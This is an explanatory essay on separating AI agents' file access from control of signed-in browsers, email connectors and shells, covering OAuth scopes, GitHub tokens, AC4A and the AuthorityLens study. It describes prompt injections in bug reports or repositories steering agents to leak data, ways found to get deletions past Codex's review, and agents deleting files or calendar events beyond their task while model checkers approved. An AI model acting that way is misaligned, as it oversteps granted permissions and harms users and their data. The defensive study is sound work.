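# Separating file access from control of logged-in browsers and email in AI agents

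## What an AI agent can reach on a personal computer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. On a personal computer, an agent may read files, run commands, use a web browser or send email. People often want it to do several of these at once, and it is difficult to keep the permissions separate. An agent allowed to read a folder of code should not also gain control of the owner's mailbox or bank account. Computer security has dealt with such problems, known as access control, for decades, but mostly for programs whose behaviour programmers had fixed in advance.

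In 2026, file access and control of logged-in browsers came together in single products. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, first worked on local files and commands. On May 7, OpenAI released an extension that let Codex use websites where its user had already signed in, according to VibecodedThis' *OpenAI Launches a Chrome Extension That Lets Codex Work in Your Browser*. In July, OpenAI began merging the Codex and ChatGPT desktop apps. The merged app can work with local files and apps, has its own browser, and connects to outside services through plugins, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026).

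Personal agents, which run errands for people who may never have written code, depend even more on accounts. Meta launched one, Muse, on September 8. The technology site tbreak reported that Muse works through email, calendars, payments and other services the user connects, and that it can use a browser with credentials the user supplies when a service has no public programming interface. OpenAI's Dots followed on September 29. Each Dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Dots have been available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers since December 2. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the thing to watch is whether mainstream consumers will give an agent progressively more access to their data.

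### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps Codex follows. The software around the model, known as the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, facts about the machine such as the current folder, and the user's request. A tool is a named operation with parameters. The Codex shell tool, for example, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and runs the model again.

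In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model calls the shell tool with a command that prints the file, and the harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt for the next round. This repeats until the model replies to the user without calling another tool, which can take hundreds of calls.

The model only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into reads, commands and clicks, so at least one piece of ordinary software could block an action before it happens. But the loop also puts the user's words into the same prompt as everyone else's. Codex labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant) to indicate how much weight it should have, but the model can still give it a different weight.

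This mixing makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text that an agent reads and follows as if it were its user's instruction. An attacker without access to the computer can put one wherever the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email, or a comment in a source file.

Filtering such text out is hard because agents have to follow some of the instructions they find. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a tool's documentation is meant to change what an agent does. They also imagine an agent summarizing an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and track bugs. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another and decides to summarize both, which the user would probably welcome. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes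 the task, but current agents have no reliable way to tell where an instruction came from.

Training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't guarantee that it always will. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a gatekeeper that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time. An attacker can use search and optimization to find inputs that exploit the remaining 1%. This is a good reason to ask, for each way an agent can act, which component other than the model could block the action. The answer depends a good deal on whose identity the agent is using, since most software decides what to allow by checking the identity behind a request.

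### A developer's laptop

Suppose a developer lets an agent read one project folder and asks it to summarize the open bugs. The folder contains a stranger's bug report and a file with the passwords and access keys that the project's code needs to reach its database and other services.

Outside the folder, the laptop has an SSH key, a small file that lets whoever holds it log in to remote servers as the developer. The browser is signed in to the developer's email and to a bank, and a mail connector links the agent to the developer's mailbox through the mail provider's programming interface. The request for a bug summary involves none of these.

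### Files and the command shell

A file tool lists, opens or changes files. The harness carries out these operations, normally under the developer's own account, so the operating system treats its requests as the developer's. Operating systems were developed to separate human users from one another. They are much weaker at separating a user from the programs that the user starts, and by default many would let the harness read the SSH key as well as the bug report. The harness is the component best placed to block such access, provided that it compares each file's location with the folder the developer granted.

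The command shell is the text interface through which programmers start other programs. With a shell tool, the agent is no longer limited to the operations built into the harness. It can print a file, delete it, or upload it to a web server. It can also use the developer's SSH key to log in to a remote machine as the developer. The harness can inspect a command and ask the user about it before running it, but the wording of a command doesn't reliably show its effects. For example, a command that runs a project's tests runs whatever code the tests contain.

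A sandbox blocks access more firmly by enforcing limits on the files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. If the sandbox excludes the SSH key, any attempt to read the key fails, regardless of what the model chose to do or how harmless the command looked.

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides. It does not cover tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to agents, so those tools have to enforce their own limits. If the developer's mail connector were an MCP tool, it would keep working no matter how tightly the sandbox restricted the shell.

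### The browser, clean or signed in

An agent's abilities in a browser depend mostly on what the browser has stored. A separate, clean browser starts without cookies, the small pieces of data that sites use to recognize a signed-in user, so websites treat the agent as an anonymous visitor. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the Codex app's own browser for public pages and for previewing work on the local machine, and the extension for tasks that require the user to be signed in, on sites such as Gmail, Salesforce or a company's internal tools.

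The Codex extension for Chrome works inside the user's existing profile. This lets the agent use the profile's cookies, session storage, access tokens, and saved passwords that Chrome fills in automatically (*Codex for Chrome*, 2026). When the agent opens a bank's website, the bank receives the user's cookies and treats the request as the user's. The bank can still refuse anything it would refuse the user, such as a payment without a second password.

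Chrome asks the user only once, at installation, to accept permissions that may include "Read and change all your data on all websites". After that, Codex by default asks the user before it uses each new website.

An agent's browser may start with no logged-in accounts, but the user can add them later. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own state, separate from the Chrome profile, but users can sign in to websites there too, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The agent then visits those sites as the user until the session ends or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI's documentation used to say that ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote machine, would not sign in anywhere, but in August 2026 Notebookcheck reported that it now could. According to the report, the agent stops at the login page and the user types the password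 into a form, which sends it directly to the remote browser.

### Connectors and OAuth

A connector sends requests to a service's programming interface instead of using its web page. Its permission usually comes through OAuth, a standard that Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes as enabling an outside application to obtain limited access to a service. With OAuth, users don't need to give the application their passwords, as they did before. According to a late draft of the standard from the IETF, which publishes it, the application requests access, the user approves, and an authorization server issues an access token, a string that denotes a specific scope, a lifetime and other attributes of the access.

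A scope is a named kind of access. Google divides access to Gmail into more than a dozen scopes and sorts them by how much they expose. An application that requests a "restricted" scope has to pass a stricter review than one that requests only a "sensitive" scope.

| Gmail scope | What it allows | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.send | Send email on the user's behalf | Sensitive |
| gmail.metadata | View labels and headers, but not the body of messages | Restricted |
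| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, without immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |
| mail.google.com | Read, compose, send and permanently delete all email | Restricted |

Google puts permission only to send email in a lower class than permission only to read it. The classes are based on how much user data an application can access, and an application that can only send email cannot read any of the mailbox.

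The mail provider enforces the scopes on its own servers. According to Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained*, it rejects any call outside them, so a token with read-only scope cannot send a message even if the application's code tries to. A message sent through the connector goes out under the developer's address, but the token belongs to the application, and the developer can revoke it without changing a password. When the agent uses the signed-in browser, the provider sees the developer's ordinary session.

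The company that makes the agent largely determines how narrow the token is, because it decides which scopes to request. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* explains that a user who connects Google apps must approve every permission requested for the apps selected, and can grant less only by selecting fewer apps. ChatGPT has separate settings for when it asks before reading or acting, but OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing them does not revoke access already granted at the provider.

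### The screen

An agent that controls the screen works much as a person would. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and the harness performs them. ChatGPT Work, the agent that OpenAI introduced in July, can carry out tasks this way across the user's apps and web browser, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. The agent can also use programs that have no programming interface. It acts as whoever is signed in to the app or website it is using, so on the developer's laptop it acts as the developer, including in email and online banking.

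It is hard to find a good point at which to block an agent's actions. An operating system can deny a program all control of the mouse, but it cannot distinguish a click that archives a message from one that deletes it. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clicks and keystrokes too low-level for writing security rules. They describe a system, ceLLMate, that checks the HTTP requests a browser agent sends to websites, because the meaning of an action is visible there. This helps with websites, but a program that works entirely on the laptop may send no such requests.

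An agent can therefore reach the developer's email through the connector, the signed-in browser or the screen, and a different component can block each route.

### Least privilege

The usual standard for judging such arrangements is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. In The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026), Joe Sullivan, a former chief security officer of Facebook, similarly advises early adopters of personal agents to "start narrow" and widen access only as the agent earns trust.

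The principle is fairly easy to apply to a phone app because the app has a fixed purpose. Its developer can list the permissions it needs, and others can check the list against the code. An agent's purpose isn't fixed until someone types a request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". For this request, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session.

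When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should have different permissions. One option is to wipe the agent's context (the text it has accumulated so far) and set the new permissions from the new request alone. That is secure, but the agent loses whatever it had learned. If the context is kept, the new permissions have to be set while it still contains text from strangers.

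## A permission names a data source and an action

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define a permission as an authorized operation on a resource and write it as a pair. Examples include reading the issues in one code repository and sending email from one account. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds the conditions under which the agent may act, but these only make sense once the action and resource are specified.

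A rule that specifies only the data source or only the action leaves the other up to the model. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool called send_money, which takes a recipient and an amount. A list of allowed tools can allow the agent to use send_money, but the model can then fill in any recipient.

A permission that names only the data source is just as broad. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, where programmers keep shared code, through an older kind of token with a scope called "repo". The token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, for use on any repository its user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two read-only tools in that repository. They also cite a reported attack in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and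 publish their contents. A token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented the attack.

Even when permissions name both a data source and an action, it can be unclear which of two grants is smaller. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looks at the task of reading project information in BigQuery, a Google database service. One sufficient grant covers 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. Another covers 565 operations across 27 services but is read-only. On Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's email and other services, about 30–33% of tasks had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% on Google's interfaces. Xu built the tasks from the companies' published tables, so these figures don't show how often real agents run into the problem. When it arises, whoever sets up the agent has to decide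 whether breadth or the power to change things is the greater worry. Microsoft's four-level privilege scale often doesn't help. For example, it puts two permissions at the same level although one covers 355 operations and the other 11.

### Why reading a repository should not bring control of connected apps

Suppose the developer has let the agent read the project folder, and the laptop also has a mail connector. The argument that the first grant should not bring control of the second has four premises:

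- The developer gave the grant for a purpose.
- Sending or approving something in the developer's name does a different kind of harm from reading.
- Reading is how hostile text reaches the agent.
- If a task turns out to need the mailbox, the agent can ask for it.

Recent work on agents gives some support to the premise about purpose. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of reusable instruction packages called skills, points out that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that permission to fix a failing test should not include write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software.

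Access to a folder is weak evidence that a developer trusts an agent in general. Some developers who let an agent into a private codebase may have that trust, and a second question about email may irritate them. If a developer says they trust the agent with email too, that should count as a further grant. But even a well-meaning agent can misunderstand a request. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to find room on a calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting existing events.

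Reading and sending can cause different harms, so consent to one is little evidence of consent to the other. Reading exposes information to the agent and to the company that runs its model. A sent message reaches other people, who may act on it because it came from the developer, and an approval can commit the developer to a payment or a change in the code. Sending isn't always worse. A leaked SSH key can do more damage than a foolish email, and Wei and Xiong (2026) note in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that revoking read access does not recall information already released. Parkinson and colleagues also distinguish the actions in their scoring, which counts reading as 1, writing as 3 and administration as 9, and they use a separate label to mark whether the data is sensitive.

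The premise about hostile text is the strongest answer to the objection from trust. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) cites a study in which prompt injections succeeded up to 84% of the time against production coding editors. The developer may trust the agent but has no reason to trust the stranger who filed the bug report it reads. Giving an agent broad permission to read is therefore a reason to be more cautious about letting it send. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for authorizing each action separately instead of trusting an agent broadly at the start.

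The last premise relies on Saltzer and Schroeder's old rule, recalled in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), that lack of access should be the default. A mistake in the access rules then tends to show up as a blocked task, which the user notices. Asking for access step by step also need not lead to a larger total grant. In Xu's simulation of 23,448 workflows built from Google's tables, step-by-step requests produced the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases.

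A harder objection is that tasks often need more access than the user specifies. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the read-only token that would have stopped the GitHub attack would also have blocked the user's next task, fixing a failing build. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models misjudge what access a task needs, both withholding necessary access and granting unnecessary access.

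*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 software operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, each with a known set of permitted targets. In all three products, a model checks proposed actions in place of the user. These checkers approved 54–93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved.

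Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as the owner and the project. On the same recorded actions, wrong approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Wrongly blocked actions fell from 42% to 2% for Claude Code and from 29% to 2% for Qwen Code. When the agents reran the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the results apply to complete statements of the limits, and real users may write worse ones.

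The objection is correct that requests are incomplete, but they omit limits on the agent as well as access it needs. Granting broad access in advance provides the needed access without setting those limits.

Permission prompts still have a drawback, since many people seem to stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users approved 93% of prompts. They propose short leases instead of standing access. In their illustrative simulation, an agent fixing a build holds write access for six minutes and then gives it up. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would do this reliably. The case for leases looks strongest for something like the mailbox, which coding tasks seldom need, so users would rarely be prompted.

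### How AC4A represents and checks permissions

AC4A, short for Access Control for Agents, lets software check permissions that pair a resource with an action. It compares each access the agent attempts with the permissions the user has granted. Sharma and Grossman treat the agent as untrusted and do not try to detect prompt injection. Their system assumes that the user grants the right permissions and that each application describes its own resources correctly.

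An application describes its resources as a tree. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days, and each level covers everything below it. Directories can contain other directories to any depth. An application can also offer several ways to divide the same data, such as grouping credit card transactions by month or by how recent they are.

Sharma and Grossman use the term "resource value specification" for a path with values filled in. `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` stands for the events on one day. A question mark matches any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` stands for every January. AC4A itself does not interpret these values.

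A permission consists of one specification and one action. Actions are labels that the application chooses, usually read, write and create. No action includes another, so permission to write to a calendar doesn't include permission to read it.

Each application supplies a function for comparing permissions, `resource_difference(Need, Have)`, which returns the part of the need that a grant does not cover. If an agent needs the calendar from 9:00 to 12:00 and has a grant for 9:00 to 11:00, a precise function returns 11:00 to 12:00. A cautious function may return the whole interval, which can block a legitimate request but does not allow anything beyond the grant.

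When the agent attempts an access, AC4A works as follows:

1. It takes one action that the access requires and collects the user's grants for that action only.
2. It lists the resources the access needs for that action.
3. It goes through the collected grants one at a time, replacing each item on the list with whatever `resource_difference` returns for it.
4. If anything remains on the list after the last grant, it denies the access.
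5. If the list is empty, it moves to the next action, and it allows the access once every action has passed.

The guarantee depends on the application's function. Sharma and Grossman write that the check is sound as long as the function never returns resources outside the original need. That condition is too weak, since a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, and the check would then treat any grant as covering every need for the same action. The function must also return every resource that the agent needs and the grant doesn't cover.

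### The check on the developer's laptop

Suppose the developer grants read access to `Directory(home)::Directory(dev)::Directory(project)`, and the agent calls a file tool to open the bug report. AC4A determines that the call requires read access to `Directory(home)::Directory(dev)::Directory(project)::File(bug.txt)`. It finds one read grant. The file lies inside the granted folder, so `resource_difference` returns nothing and the agent gets the file.

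If the agent tries to read the SSH key, the function returns the whole need because the key is in another folder. No other read grant exists, so AC4A denies the access. The agent can, however, read the file of passwords inside the project folder, because AC4A currently extends permission on a folder to everything in it and allows no exceptions. To block that access, the developer would have to grant the other files and subfolders separately, or move the passwords.

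Sharma and Grossman provide no tree for email, but their rules allow one in which an account contains recipients. Suppose a prompt injection in the bug report leads the agent to try to email a stranger. The call needs the action send on `Account(work)::Recipient(stranger)`. AC4A finds no send grants to subtract, so it denies the call. It doesn't consider the read grant, so the result would be the same even if the developer had let the agent read the entire disk.

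Now suppose the developer allows email to a colleague, Ana, and the agent addresses a message to both Ana and the stranger. The list starts with both recipients, and the grant removes Ana. The stranger remains, so AC4A denies the whole call. Its dashboard shows the user what remained on the list, to help them decide whether to grant more. Here it would show an address that the developer doesn't recognize.

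All this applies only to calls that pass through the check, and a shell command might reach the network by another route.

### Enforcement on programming interfaces and web pages

For a programming interface, the application supplies a permission function that turns the name and arguments of each call into the permissions that call needs. For a request covering January 1 to February 15, the function could return 46 separate days or, less exactly, January and February. AC4A cannot verify the result, so if the function returns only January, a user who granted only January will unknowingly expose the first 15 days of February as well.

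For web pages, a configuration file links page elements to resources and actions. In Sharma and Grossman's file for Outlook Calendar, the grid of events requires read permission, the "New event" button create permission, and the "Save" button write permission. The file can also take values from the page, such as the displayed month. AC4A covers any element the agent lacks permission for before the agent sees the page, and checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

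The two routes have different defaults. Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring broad permissions for a call that the permission function doesn't recognize, so that the call usually fails. An unrecognized element on a web page stays visible and needs no permission. This default is practical because most elements are headings, logos and the like, but if a site adds a button, the agent can use it until someone updates the file.

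Sharma and Grossman first tried AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game, protecting the history of past games. Without permissions, the agent could neither list nor delete past games. Read permission let it list them, but it also needed write permission to delete them. The web version gave the same results, although its file treated all the delete buttons alike, while the programming interface could allow the deletion of a single game.

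The other case study involved booking a flight with Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. After the user granted read access to June 2026, the agent could check that month, but AC4A blocked it from reading July or adding an event on June 29. The agent could search for flights with read permission, but it needed create permission for a specific flight to book it and another grant to read the credit card. The same permissions applied whether an agent used programming interfaces or a browser. For the developer's email, one rule against sending could therefore cover both the connector and the webmail page.

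The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves and created the permissions by hand. The case studies show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how many permissions ordinary work would require or how often a missing permission would stop that work.

Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining the mappings the most significant practical limitation. They wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. AC4A also has no conditions on amounts, so a rule allowing purchases under $200 would need its own node in the tree. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent given write permission to change one event could later use it to delete another on the same date. AC4A does not specify which permissions a task should have, although it can infer them with a language model.

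### Gmail scopes and GitHub tokens

Gmail and GitHub both enforce permissions on their own servers, but they divide data sources and actions differently. The Gmail scopes described earlier separate actions such as reading and sending, but they do very little to limit which mail an app can access. Google lists no scope for a single label, sender or range of dates. Some scopes for Gmail add-ons work only while the user has the add-on running, but an agent with the ordinary read-only scope can read the whole mailbox. Google does tell developers, in *Restricted scope verification*, not to request full access if their apps only send occasional email.

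GitHub's older tokens define both the data source and the action broadly. The repo scope covers all data in the private repositories a user can access, and the token doesn't have to expire. GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens with more than 50 separate permissions, and users can set each one to no access, read, or read and write. A token can, for example, read issues without reading the code.

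The user also chooses which repositories the token covers and when it expires, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. Code has a separate permission from workflows, the files that define automated pipelines. A developer can therefore let an agent change the code to fix a failing test without letting it edit the pipeline.

Write permission on a fine-grained GitHub token always includes read permission, and every fine-grained token can read all public repositories, any of which could contain hostile text. Users who want to contribute to a public repository without being a member still need an older type of token, which gives much wider access.

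| System | Resources a grant can single out | Actions it can single out | What comes bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail scopes | Usually the whole mailbox | Reading, sending, changing settings and others | Drafting comes with sending |
| GitHub repo scope | All repositories the user can access | None | Reading comes with writing |
| GitHub fine-grained token | Chosen repositories and kinds of content | Read, write and sometimes administer | Every token can read public repositories |
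| AC4A | Anything in the application's tree | Any the application defines | A folder comes with everything in it |

### Hard cases

Many websites email a one-time code or a password-reset link when someone tries to sign in. An agent with read-only access to the mailbox can read these, and may be able to use them to enter accounts that the developer never connected. Gmail's metadata scope hides the body of each message but still shows the subject line, where some services put the code. In AC4A, an email application could divide the mailbox by label and let the agent read only messages about the project. The application could not easily grant access to everything except the codes, for the same reason that the developer could not exclude the password file.

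Gmail has no permission that lets an agent draft emails but not send them. Google's *Method* page for creating drafts lists three scopes that permit it, and all three also permit sending. Drafting seems much safer than sending, since the user can read the draft first. A product can still offer its agent a tool that only writes drafts, but the product's own software then has to prevent sending, because Google's servers would accept a request to send.

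Microsoft's *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission, by contrast, lets an app create, read, update and delete mail in work and school accounts but not send it. An agent with this permission can therefore prepare drafts for the user, but it can also delete the user's mail. From December 31, 2026, apps will need a higher permission to change the subject, body or recipients of any message except a draft, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026).

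The most awkward requests look like reads but change something. Opening a link in an email can confirm a subscription. And if an agent fetches a web address that contains the text of the developer's password file, whoever runs the server receives the passwords. Wei and Xiong also warn about fetches that leak data, and add that a tool's behaviour can change while its name and parameters stay the same.

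AC4A can have this problem if the application's mapping is poorly written. Sharma and Grossman's sample function for a calendar chooses the action from words in the name of the call. Names containing "reserve", "create" or "add" count as create, and names containing "update", "edit" or "modify" count as write. Everything else counts as read, so a call named delete_event would need only read permission. This is sample code, and a stricter function would require write permission for any name it didn't recognize.

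Wei and Xiong propose defining an agent's authority by its effects: what it reads, what it discloses and to whom, what it changes, and how much it spends. They have specified this model but not measured it in use. AC4A could express part of it, because one call can require several permissions. For example, fetching an outside address could require permission to read the page and permission to send data to that server. Someone still has to know what a request does before the agent makes it, and for many websites only the site's developers know.

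## Why read-only access can still carry the power to act

A permission that names a data source and an action describes what an agent may do directly, but the agent may be able to cause much more. *Robust Composition*, a 2006 doctoral thesis by the computer scientist Mark Miller, distinguishes between a program's permissions and its authority. Its permissions are the operations the rules let it perform itself. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects that pass through other programs.

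Suppose the developer's agent may write to one folder on the laptop but has no direct access to the company's website. If another program copies that folder to the website every night, the agent can change the website by changing the folder. If that program published only pages that an editor had approved, the agent would have the same permissions but less authority. An agent's authority therefore depends on how the programs around it behave as well as on its permissions.

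An agent with read-only access to a folder may still be able to change things outside it. If the folder contains a database password and the agent can connect to the database, it may be able to delete every record.

### How AuthorityLens measures authority

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured the authority of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Each has several modes, which differ in what the agent may do and when it has to ask. Codex has three modes, OpenCode two and Gemini CLI four. Each Gemini CLI mode can run with or without a second model that reviews the agent's actions, making 13 configurations in total.

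The researchers compared these configurations on a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. These include 146 involving files, 99 involving developing and delivering software, 62 involving applications and business records, and 57 involving identity and access. Each entry is defined by its result. A deletion counts if the intended files are gone and the others remain, whichever command removed them, and a deployment counts only if the running application has changed. The researchers inspected the products' source code and carried out the operations in test environments with made-up data and credentials.

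They then worked out who has to take part in each outcome. The possible participants are the agent, the user who approves its requests, a model that reviews those requests, and any agents that the first agent starts. A group is sufficient for an outcome if its members can bring that outcome about without anyone else. A sufficient group is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient.

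Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that owes a client compensation. If the case handler can make the payment directly, the handler alone is a minimal sufficient coalition. If a payment reviewer has to approve it, the coalition is the handler and the reviewer. If the handler has no access to payments, no coalition can make the payment.

An outcome that can be reached in several ways can have several minimal coalitions. The measures use the smallest one available in any state the configuration permits. If an agent can delete a file with either a command the user reviews or one nobody reviews, the deletion requires only the agent. An approval step therefore changes the result only if it covers every route that would otherwise need fewer participants.

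The study has two measures for a whole configuration:

- **System authority** is the share of the 599 outcomes that at least one coalition can bring about.
- **Authority separation** is the average size of the smallest coalition, taken over the outcomes that are possible.

In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, 597 of the 599 outcomes are possible. The agent can bring about 318 of them alone and needs the user's approval for the other 279. The calculation is:

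System authority = 597 / 599 = 0.997

Authority separation = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 876 / 597 = 1.467

A separation of 1 would mean that no outcome ever needs a second participant.

### What the agents' modes change

The table gives the number of participants that each configuration requires.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One participant | Two | Three | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
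| Codex, ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, automatic review | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
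| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

OpenCode and Gemini both have a mode called Plan, in which the agent is supposed to work out what to do before doing it. OpenCode's version restricts the agent's ordinary file editor but leaves it an unsandboxed command shell. The agent can also hand work to other agents that have the same shell access. As a result, Plan mode allows the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, and a single agent can bring about all of them. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

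Chen and colleagues identify the shell as the most important source of authority in all three products. An agent can use it to reach databases, network programs, and the command-line clients of online services where the user has already signed in. They treat such a sign-in as part of the starting conditions, so it doesn't add a participant. If a developer signed in to a cloud service from the terminal last week, an agent with an unrestricted shell can use that service today without the developer's further involvement.

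Switching to Codex's Full Access mode to avoid interruptions adds only two outcomes to those the agent can help bring about: changing a password and activating membership of a group. The larger change is that the agent no longer needs anyone's approval, which raises the share of possible outcomes it can bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

In Codex's automatic review mode, that second participant is a model called Guardian, which inspects proposed actions under a permission profile configured as read-only. Guardian could still bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself. Of these, 104 were reads, but 27 changed the state of things such as running shells, terminals and channels between programs, and three involved login records or operations with administrator rights. A program can affect other programs without writing to a file, for example by sending a message to one that is already running.

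Explore, OpenCode's helper agent for looking through code, is another example. It can bring about all 537 outcomes, as many as the main Build agent. Chen and colleagues call this replication, because it adds another participant that can act alone. A required reviewer has the opposite effect. When Gemini's model review is on, nearly every outcome needs one more participant, although the number of possible outcomes stays the same.

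The study also supports the earlier case for using sandboxes rather than inspecting commands. It includes eight forced deletions, five inside the project folder and three outside it. Codex sends certain deletion commands for review, but the researchers found ways to get the same result without triggering the review. Inside the project folder, this let the agent delete files without review. Outside it, the sandbox still blocked the deletion until a reviewer approved it. OpenCode had no sandbox, so avoiding the review let the agent delete files outside the folder without approval. The researchers reported these findings privately to OpenAI and OpenCode on September 25, 2026.

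These results describe versions from August 2026 and show what is possible, without estimating how often it happens. All outcomes have equal weight, so a harmless read counts as much as a change to someone's access rights. If the analysis missed a route, the real system authority could be higher and the real number of required participants lower. Even a careless reviewer counts as a full participant, which is generous given how readily people approve permission prompts. These problems affect the contrast between the two Plan modes less, because that contrast depends on whether the agent has a shell at all.

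### How a readable secret lets an agent act

Even when a mode is named accurately, reading can lead to action if a file contains a secret. Passwords, SSH keys and access tokens are data that a service accepts as proof of permission. An operating system checks whether a program may read the file that contains them, but it can't stop a remote service from accepting them later.

An agent can turn such a file into an action if the secret still works, the service accepts it from wherever the agent is running, and the agent has some way to present it. The agent can also pass the secret to someone else who presents it. On the developer's laptop, the project folder contains passwords for the database. What these allow depends on the agent's other tools:

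| What the agent has besides read access to the folder | What the secrets make possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The passwords reach the company that runs the model, but the agent cannot log in |
| A tool that fetches any web address | The agent can send the passwords to a stranger, who can try to log in |
| A shell with network access | The agent can log in to the database and use every right the password gives |
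| The same shell, and read access to the SSH key | The agent can log in to remote servers as the developer |

The developer granted read access to the folder in all four cases. In the third, that access may also let the agent delete customer records, which the developer would probably have refused to allow if asked. The agent could try to delete them because of a prompt injection in the stranger's bug report, or while trying in good faith to reproduce the bug.

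A program that reads a logged-in session's cookies from the browser's store on disk may be able to act as the user, just as it could with the SSH key. Browsers usually encrypt this store, so copying the file may not be enough. Still, a coding agent should have no access to the browser's profile folder or the SSH key.

Some secrets are much safer to leak than others. A stolen OAuth token, for example, allows only the actions within its scope. The developer could give the project a database password that permits only reading, or have the database accept connections only from the company's network. If the mail connector's token stays on the agent company's servers, reading the laptop's disk won't reveal it.

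Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, recommends protecting SSH keys with a passphrase and moving tokens into a password manager or similar store. These steps make a stolen file less useful, but they do less to restrain an agent that can run programs the user has already signed in to. For instance, a cloud service's command-line client can attach the user's credentials to each request, so the agent can use the account without seeing a password.

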